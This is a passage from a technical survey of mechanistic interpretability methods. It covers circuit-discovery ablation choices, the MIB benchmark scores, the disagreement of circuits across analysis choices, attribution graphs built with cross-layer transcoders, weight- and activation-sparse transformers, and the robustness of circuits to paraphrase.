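Some of these choices have a clear answer. For example, researchers who propose a circuit of edges should ablate edges when they test it. Other choices, such as which values replace the ablated activations, depend on the research question. On an IOI prompt, GPT-2 has to determine that a name comes next before it can choose the right one. Replacing activations with their average over IOI prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit has to do both. Without a description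 of the ablation, readers therefore can't tell which task a circuit's faithfulness score measures.

### A common benchmark

One response is to have everyone make the same choices. In 2025, a large group of interpretability researchers released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its circuit-finding part covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks that include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It specifies the corrupted version of every prompt and keeps one test set secret.

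MIB also avoids choosing a single circuit size. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model, its two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

A higher *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is better, as is a lower *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD). A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If its circuits instead favored the right answer 1.5 times as strongly as the model does at every size, its CPR would improve to 1.5 but its CMD would worsen to 0.5.

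*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on MIB. Different teams led on the two scores, CPR and CMD. Averaging the edge scores of several methods gave the strongest CPR. On IOI in GPT-2, it raised the CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG. The team with especially strong CMD results discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when it resampled the training prompts.

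*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAttr, the method in first place by September 2026. MAttr learns a score for every component or edge. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size, patches most of the signal in everything ranked below that size, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the right answer. A single run thus produces a ranking for all circuit sizes. On the secret test set, MAttr scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

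Perfect agreement with the model gives a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 requires circuits that overshoot the model by a wide margin. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found in *Slaying the Hydra* that most of MAttr's CPR lead on MIB's public test set came from overshoot. Their own method, JuntaLearner, had a better CMD than MAttr, but MAttr's circuits were more faithful on a summary that gives more weight to small circuits.

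Vaidyanathan and colleagues have a competing method to promote, but Arora and colleagues describe the same flaw in CPR. They add that the score depends mostly on large circuits. Even a random ranking gains about 0.25 from circuits that contain between half and all of the model, because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit is the whole model. Their alternative measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer and uses logarithmically spaced circuit sizes.

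*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components that oppose the right answer. These components have strong effects, so they enter the circuit early and pull its faithfulness far below 1. The objection has some merit for small circuits, but faithfulness above 1 is a worse fault in a study that aims to explain the intact model, because a researcher can produce it by leaving out the opposing components. An improvement on both scores is more convincing than an improvement on one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that a correction for curvature in the model's response to patching beat EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of six settings.

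### When the better circuit gets the worse score

Hanna and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap. This works only if the more faithful circuit is also the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on pairs of equal-sized circuits. They call a pair *misranked* if the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduces the model's behaviour on new prompts less well than the other circuit does.

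Geng and colleagues expected circuits to be misranked because ablation also changes the inputs to the parts of the model that remain, an effect they call *context distortion*. Those parts receive a mixture of ordinary and replaced signals that the intact model may never produce. One circuit may happen to perform better than another on this mixture, and so earn a higher score, without being closer to what the model normally does.

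They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks with published circuits, including IOI, and made every circuit the same size as the published one. Faithfulness was the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The yardstick for behaviour was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. For one task, in which the model has to complete a range of years, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a later year. With signals from other prompts as the ablation, the misranked share of pairs was:

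| Discovery method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in misranked pairs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP (learns a mask over edges) | 13.2% | 1.96 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |

The losses are small. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point difference is three answers out of 300. They set no minimum difference for these rates, and some of the reversals may be sampling noise.

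Noise is a less likely explanation for the zero-ablation results. With zero ablation, the faithfulness score misranked 38–44% of the pairs, and the average loss for Edge-SP was almost 12 points. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues randomly changed the published circuits while keeping their size the same. On the task with years, zero ablation misranked 53% of the pairs, which is no better than chance, and the average loss was 26 points.

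To test whether context distortion was responsible, they selected 100 misranked pairs that differed by at least half a point and stayed misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some edges outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one partial restoration reversed the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges was enough, typically just the edges into one component.

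This shows that the ranking can depend on a few replaced signals. It is weaker evidence that the replacements had corrupted a correct ranking, because the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair. If it could overturn correct rankings just as easily, the 96 successes would be little evidence of this. Geng and colleagues also accept that restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

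A more basic limitation is that the yardstick also uses ablation. To see which answer a circuit gives, Geng and colleagues had to replace everything outside it, always with signals from other prompts. The score and the yardstick in the table above therefore use the same kind of ablation. They differ in the prompts and in what they measure, since a small change in the output distribution can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. The 13–24% is the rate at which two ablation-based measures disagree, and both could be wrong about the intact model. The results with zeros also depend on the choice of yardstick, because someone who chose zero ablation instead would conclude that resampling misranks the circuits.

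Geng and colleagues defend their choice by showing that it usually gives high scores to circuits that should be good. The published IOI circuit matched the model's answers 99% of the time, and ten circuits in small models with known mechanisms scored at least 97%. Agreement usually fell as they replaced more of a published circuit. However, the published circuit for completing Python documentation scored only 34%. A circuit can also produce the model's answers by a different method from the model's own, so even a perfect score would not establish that the circuit is the model's mechanism.

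### Thousands of defensible analyses

Geng and colleagues varied the ablation and the metric but kept the circuits fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied nearly every choice at once, using a method from psychology in which researchers repeat an analysis under every combination of reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds. Mahale applied the method to IOI in GPT-2 small, took every option from published software, and set the plan in advance.

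The grid crossed six discovery objectives with seven kinds of ablation, four corrupted prompts (where the ablation used one), four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds. A seventh objective crashed on every run, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit satisfied the threshold rule. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit and a claim. One metric, comprehensiveness, was used in a quarter of all the specifications but in 52% of those that produced a circuit.

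A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where in the model the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The claims are meant to resemble what a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to submit technical documentation, including the system's "general logic" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to interpret its outputs.

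Two randomly chosen specifications led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the specifications, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28%. Mahale proposes that a claim should be filed only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of defensible analyses agree on it, depending on how strict the regulator is. The IOI claims did not meet even the 80% threshold. If all analysts had used the same metric, the disagreement would have fallen to 59.4%. Standardising any other single choice would have reduced it by about three percentage points at most.

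The median Jaccard overlap between two circuits was only 4%, but a low overlap can result from a difference in size alone. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1% with it. Mahale's counts of circuits at each size imply that in about 47% of all pairs, the larger circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the smaller, so their overlap could not exceed 4% even if the larger contained the smaller.

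Circuit size also distorts the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits and converted them into claims in the same way. The random sets disagreed in only 67.7% of pairs, fewer than the discovered circuits did, because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and always leads to the same claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%, so discovery does find something that persists across analyses.

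The 27.5% is an average across circuit sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges all led to the same claim, while those with 2,000 or fewer disagreed in 34–58% of pairs, depending on their size. Researchers usually want small circuits, because a circuit of 10,000 edges explains little.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real documentation. The Act's general wording does not require naming a dominant group of layers, and a different way of turning circuits into claims would give different rates. The hand-made IOI circuit runs from heads that detect the repeated name to heads that copy the answer. A statement that names one part of the model leaves out some of these steps, so two analysts could file contradictory claims about partly overlapping circuits. A statement that describes the steps might be better. The grid also covered only discovery objectives from one family of gradient-based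 methods, not searches such as ACDC.

The study's main limitation is that it covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. Larger models have more components, which could increase or reduce the disagreement.

### Unrelated mistakes and interchangeable circuits

Different claims about Mahale's circuits would matter less if the circuits all did the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues had found such circuits in Pythia models, with different edges but almost equal performance on one another's inputs. Mahale used a measure from their paper to test the IOI circuits and concluded that they are functionally unrelated.

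The measure records whether each circuit is right or wrong on every prompt. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but circuits also agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were independent. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

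At one end of the range, the circuits were right on only 51% of prompts, which is close to guessing between two names. Circuits that cannot do the task have no shared method for kappa to detect. At the other end, they were right on 95%, so any two of them must agree on at least 90% of prompts. A kappa near zero then means only that their few mistakes fall on different prompts. This rules out identical behavior, but the circuits could still share the main computation and fail on different prompts because each lacks different minor edges.

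Bayat Makou and colleagues instead asked whether the model handles common and rare words in the same way, and they kept the discovery method and the ablation fixed. Their transfer tests measured average accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual mistakes differ. Even if the model does handle both kinds of words in the same way, that would not show that circuits found for a task by different procedures are equivalent.

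Both findings can therefore be true. A search that follows a fixed procedure may choose arbitrarily among redundant edges and still capture the same computation. Changing the ablation signal changes which part of the computation the circuit has to perform, as in the model that counts "x" characters, so circuits from different procedures can also differ in function. The findings also came from different models and tasks, which could explain some of the difference between them.

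Mahale's grid could help separate these explanations. Among accurate circuits of equal size, those found with the same ablation signal should share more of their mistakes than those found with different signals. If they don't, the choice of signal probably isn't what makes the circuits behave differently.

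## What feature-level circuits leave out, and what sparser models change

Most of the circuits discussed so far consist of attention heads, MLPs and the edges between them. Such a circuit can show that an MLP matters for a behaviour, but not what the MLP computes. *Attribution graphs* instead use learned features as nodes, and each graph explains one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the current form of the method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

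### Building an attribution graph

SAEs are awkward for this purpose because they describe activations, not computations. To find out how a latent before an MLP affects a latent after it, a researcher would have to work through the MLP's nonlinear function. A *transcoder* has the same structure as an SAE, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can take the MLP's place. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

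$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the latents' values at layer $\ell'$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. When a CLT replaces all the MLPs at once, the errors build up from layer to layer. The 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, so very easy tokens did not inflate this figure.

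Ameisen and colleagues therefore build the graph from a second copy of the model, which they fit to a single prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position attends to the others, and the divisors in its normalisation steps. The copy reuses these values without recomputing them.
2. They replace the MLPs with the CLT and add back whatever the CLT got wrong at each layer and position, as a fixed *error term*.
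3. They draw a node for every active latent, input token, error term and likely output token. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the strength $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the value of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of $s$ on the input to $t$.
4. They prune the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.

After the second step, the copy reproduces every activation and output of the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that this holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. The match also isn't evidence that the latents are good, because adding error terms would produce the same match with any dictionary, even a random one.

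One graph traces how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents for saying D, A and G in the right positions, and these promote "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by changing attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

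To prune a graph, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This removes about 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a latent that opposes the answer counts as much as one that supports it.

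A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers group similar latents by hand into "supernodes" and draw a simplified diagram of the parts that interest them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, which often omit necessary but dull parts, such as latents for "this is a maths problem". The published scores therefore apply to a much larger graph than the diagram most readers see.

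### Replacement and completeness scores

Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced back any further. Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies both scores to conversations, defines them as follows:

- *Completeness* is the fraction of each node's input that comes from latents or input tokens instead of error terms, averaged over the nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more.
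- *Replacement* is the fraction of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to input tokens through latents alone.

Suppose that the output depends only on latent B. B gets 80% of its input from latent A and 20% from an error term, and A gets 75% from an input token and 25% from an error term. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60$. For completeness, the output and B each have a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0.8, so the score is

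$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 1 + 0.8} \approx 0.86.$$

Completeness gives credit for every step that is mostly explained, while replacement gives credit only for whole paths.

For one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via" (the answer is "telephone"), the graph from the 10-million-latent CLT had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning had a larger effect on completeness, which fell on an acronym prompt from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes, the default setting, and to 0.58 with 27.

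This measure of completeness differs from the one Wang and colleagues proposed for circuits, which compares how the circuit and the model behave when parts of them are disabled. A graph contains only latents that are active on the prompt, so it could have a completeness of 1 and still omit an inactive backup. It can also omit the reason for the output. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" latents that are suppressed when the model recognises a name. Explaining an answer about a famous person requires knowing that these latents are inactive and what suppressed them, but the standard graph does not include them.

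In some graphs, error terms hide nearly all of the computation. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Researchers also cannot simply discard error terms, because removing those of the residual stream from a feature circuit severely disrupts the model, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

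In its companion paper on Haiku, the Anthropic team estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Other groups have since applied the method to open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a joint project of five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, that replicated and extended the work. Replication shows that others can use the method, but a team using the same kind of dictionary will have the same blind spots.

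### The missing attention computation

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but it removes half of what attention does. The graph records which information a head moves between positions, but not why the head attends to those positions. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It does not show that the model attended to this word because "Aunt" came before it, which is the interesting part of the computation and had already been explained using older methods.

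The gaps in a graph are harder to fill by guessing when the prompt is a multiple-choice question. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to latents on the tokens after option B, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

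An attention score depends on a query and a key together, so an explanation has to assign credit to pairs of latents. If each position has a hundred active latents, every two positions have 10,000 pairs, before counting separate heads. The computation may also be spread over several heads, in which case an explanation of any single head could be misleading.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) includes attention by going back to whole components as nodes. Its graph records whether a signal enters an attention head through the query, the key or the value. In one IOI prompt, a path runs from the repeated name through the first MLP into the value input of a head in layer 8. Adding up the credit of all paths that end at a given input token shows whether that token raised or lowered the answer's logit. The graph recovers a distinction that frozen attention removes, but each MLP is again a single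 node with many unrelated functions.

### Whether a transcoder follows the model's own mechanism

An SAE that finds the wrong features still describes activations the model really has. A transcoder can make a worse mistake, because it can produce the right output by a different computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The model to be explained computes the absolute value of each input number, which takes two ReLU units:

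$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder then learned an extra latent that detects $p$ and writes the whole answer at once, so $p$ needs only one active latent instead of three. But the model does not treat $p$ specially, so an analyst who read the transcoder would wrongly report that the model had memorised $p$.

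The two computations give the same outputs at $p$ but different outputs nearby. If we raise the first number from 1 to 1.1, the model raises only the first output, while the memorising latent raises all three. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two networks' Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output responds to each input. The penalty removed the memorising latent but left some of the other latents slightly distorted. Olah presents these results as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

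CLTs have a further way to depart from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates it on a network with hand-set weights that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

in two steps. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second checks that both are true. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the network perfectly without ever activating a latent in the second layer. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The resulting graph would have a single step from the inputs to the answer, although the network cannot produce the answer without its second layer.

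The training loss encourages such shortcuts. The CLT's sparsity penalty on a latent grows with the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. If one latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, that length is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Two separate latents that each write one such vector would be penalized for a total length of 2.

Shortcuts can also improve the replacement score. On an analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 steps for a CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. If 20% of the input at every step came from error terms, a path of 2.3 steps would keep about 60% of its influence and one of 3.7 steps about 44%. Part of the CLT's higher replacement score may therefore come from its shorter paths, whether or not the model itself uses so few steps.

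Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so the evidence is indirect. In matched training runs on GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, latents in the first two layers of a CLT made nearly all the direct contributions to the top output token, while with per-layer transcoders the contributions came from layers throughout the model. We would expect both results if CLTs take shortcuts, but different groups trained the two Gemma dictionaries, so other differences between them may also contribute to the Gemma result.

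Intervening on the original model is a more direct check. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graph across 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and the influence in the graph. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the copy. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

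Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is built in, because both keep attention frozen and a change to one latent is therefore almost bound to affect the next one as predicted. Only the effects further along the path test the graph's predictions. On the prompt "36+59=", suppressing the latents for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. The path for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact, which is good evidence that the two paths are separate. But suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

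### A different dictionary gives a different graph

Because latents are not unique, the attribution graphs built from them are not unique either. Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of dictionary types shows how much the graph can change. They gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. With the CLT, all of these collapsed into latents in layer 1.

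The shorter graph is easier to read, and it loses little if the seven latents only pass on the same information. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other in turn. The CLT graph cannot show this, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfaithful if the original model works that way. Both graphs come from exact copies of the same model on the same prompt, so exactness is not a reason to prefer either one.

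Dictionary size changes the nodes too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and the latents became more specific as the CLT grew. Grouping latents into supernodes reduces the problem, since two dictionaries might divide "say 'during'" differently and still give the same group. But the grouping depends on human judgement, which none of the automatic methods they tried could replace.

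None of these comparisons retrains the same transcoder from another seed, but SAE results allow a rough estimate. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE latents on GPT-2 had an average 75% chance of reappearing. If transcoder latents reappeared at the same rate and independently of one another, a path through three of them would reappear intact about 42% of the time. The true figure could be higher because influential latents are probably more stable than average, or lower because the edges have to match as well.

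### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers can train a model whose own parts are sparse, instead of searching for sparse features in a finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. On simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on their training text. Sparser weights made the models less capable at a given size. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

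Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead. Their main model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on a signal at each token. Labels written by a language model predicted the neurons' activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss (chance is 50%). The sparse model used eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one to reach that loss.

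Researchers can test a dictionary against the sparse model's true units, a check that is usually unavailable. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP and gave both the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. They found the closest latent for each true neuron. The average cosine similarity between the vectors that the neuron and the latent write was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher with other sparsity settings and other designs.

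Earlier comparisons of transcoders and SAEs, which measured reconstruction at a given sparsity, disagreed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites one study in which transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and another in which they did worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The new test is better for judging features because it compares them with known answers.

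Its absolute numbers are less encouraging. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and this result came from conditions that no one can arrange for an ordinary model. The classical theory makes the difficulty less surprising, because even the best possible arrangement of 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions, the width of this model, would only just meet the coherence condition for eight active latents.

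Circuits in the sparse model need no dictionary for the MLPs, because their nodes are the model's own neurons. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that preserve 95% of this probability with all other neurons set to zero. Some of the 11 respond to single words such as "for" and "something", others to a character's hunger, and those in later layers promote "eat". Setting only these 11 to zero left about 20% of the original probability, while setting 11 random neurons to zero had almost no effect.

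They repeated the search on 15 more prompts with a limit of 50 neurons per circuit. In all but one of the 16 cases, a circuit reached 95% faithfulness, and the median size was 12 neurons. The removal test was harder to pass:

| Answer | Neurons needed for 95% faithfulness | Probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 1% |
| better | 10 | 4% |
| eat | 11 | 20% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
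| mirror | 3 | 91% |

Three neurons are enough to produce "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but the model can mostly predict the word without them. After 20 neurons were removed, 63% of the probability remained, and removing circuits of up to 50 neurons never brought it down to 20%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. Sparse activity made the individual units interpretable, but the computation still followed more than one path.

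The circuits also leave out attention, since their nodes are all MLP neurons. The tests keep the attention heads running, so the 11 neurons are not the whole mechanism for "eat". Like an attribution graph, each circuit is specific to one prompt.

Korznikov and colleagues trained all their models from the same seed. Another seed might well give different neurons, but this would be a less serious problem than it is for SAEs, because two sparse transformers are different models with their own units, not competing descriptions of the same model. It remains uncertain how much a sparse transformer reveals about an ordinary model. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. Compression can therefore produce the kind of mixture that the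 superposition hypothesis predicts, though an ordinary model does not learn by imitating a sparse one.

### Whether an explanation has to be complete

Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues for *pragmatic interpretability*, in which researchers work on real models and judge their progress by measurable results, even if they understand the model only in part. Leo Gao, first author of the weight-sparse paper, defends *ambitious interpretability*, which aims to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He regards this as a long-term bet that deeper understanding will still hold when models change. Barez and colleagues list both among six current research orientations.

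Nanda's position fits the results from attribution graphs fairly well. The graph for "36+59=" has error terms and frozen attention, yet researchers used it to find an intervention that changed one digit of the answer and left the other mostly unchanged. For this kind of purpose, an independent test of the result matters more than a high completeness score. The same reasoning favours simple tools over elaborate ones when both do the task equally well.

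Such tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, and a dangerous behaviour may appear only in circumstances that nobody can reproduce. Showing that a model *cannot* do something requires finding every path that could produce the behaviour, so a faithful circuit is not enough. This is the strongest reason for pursuing Gao's goal.

So far nobody has shown that a large model can meet this standard. The small sparse transformer should be close to the most favourable case, yet for 5 of its 16 circuits, removing 20 neurons still left more than 20% of the answer's probability. Necessity and sufficiency also wouldn't make a circuit unique, as Chen and colleagues' pair of IOI circuits shows. Gao is betting that training can produce models in which such cases are rare. Meanwhile, a pragmatist can use partial circuits wherever testing would reveal a mistake.

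## Whether circuits survive a rewording of the prompt

Researchers usually find circuits using prompts built from a few templates, but users word the same request in many ways. Rewording a prompt can change the model's answer, the circuit that a search returns, or the effect of ablating a circuit already found, and each can change without the others.

### Measuring the effect of a fixed circuit

Barez and colleagues propose a score for the effect of a fixed circuit. Let $s(S,x)$ be the drop in the task score when researchers ablate the components $S$ on prompt $x$. The *paraphrase consistency* of $S$ is

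$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \frac{\text{Var}[s(S,x')]}{\mathbb{E}[s(S,x')^2]}\right],$$

where $x'$ runs over paraphrases of $x$. Suppose that ablation lowers the logit difference by 3 on one wording and by 1 on another, but raises it by 1 on a third. The effects are 3, 1 and −1. Their mean is 1, their mean square is 11/3 and their variance is 8/3, so the score is $1 - 8/11$, or about 0.27. It would be 1 if the effects were all equal and 0 if they averaged out to zero.

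The score does not measure the size of the effect. A circuit with an effect of 0.01 on every wording gets a perfect 1, so the average effect should appear next to the score. The score also depends on the model's confidence. If the model's logit difference is 6 on one wording and 2 on another, and ablation halves both, the effects are 3 and 1 and the score is only 0.8. Dividing each effect by the model's logit difference on that wording would remove this discrepancy.

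Rewording a prompt can change the model's answer even if much of the computation stays the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. According to the paper, the model forms one judgement, and later components translate it into the requested format, sometimes badly.

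To test this, the researchers copied the activations of components shared by the rating and yes/no circuits from a prompt with a top rating into a yes/no prompt that would have received a negative answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed the answer at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, it did so only about 4% of the time when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Later components may have blocked the signal there, or the shared components may work differently in the two formats.

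### How much circuits vary when the wording stays the same

A circuit search uses a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give somewhat different scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it varies.

They first measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. So some of the variation comes from the model itself, because its edges matter more on some prompts than on others, and the approximation adds to it.

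Averaging over many prompts shrinks this variation, but the size threshold can turn the small differences that remain into different circuits. Suppose that two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, that each effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its average, and that only one edge fits in the circuit. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge gets the higher estimate in almost a quarter of samples and takes the stronger edge's place in the circuit.

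Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B to find circuits for IOI, subject–verb agreement and completing a range of years. They created 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. Circuits from these datasets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. The overlap was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead, and 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same kind.

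Rewording changed the circuits less than resampling did, but the comparison is not quite even. A resampled dataset lacks about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it contains less information. The researchers also did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the averages cover different tasks.

Changing the settings of the search could have a much larger effect. For the years task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with an overlap of 0.09, which implies that they shared only three edges. Two of the IOI circuits, with six and nine edges, shared just one. But the IOI circuits in this comparison gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's answers.

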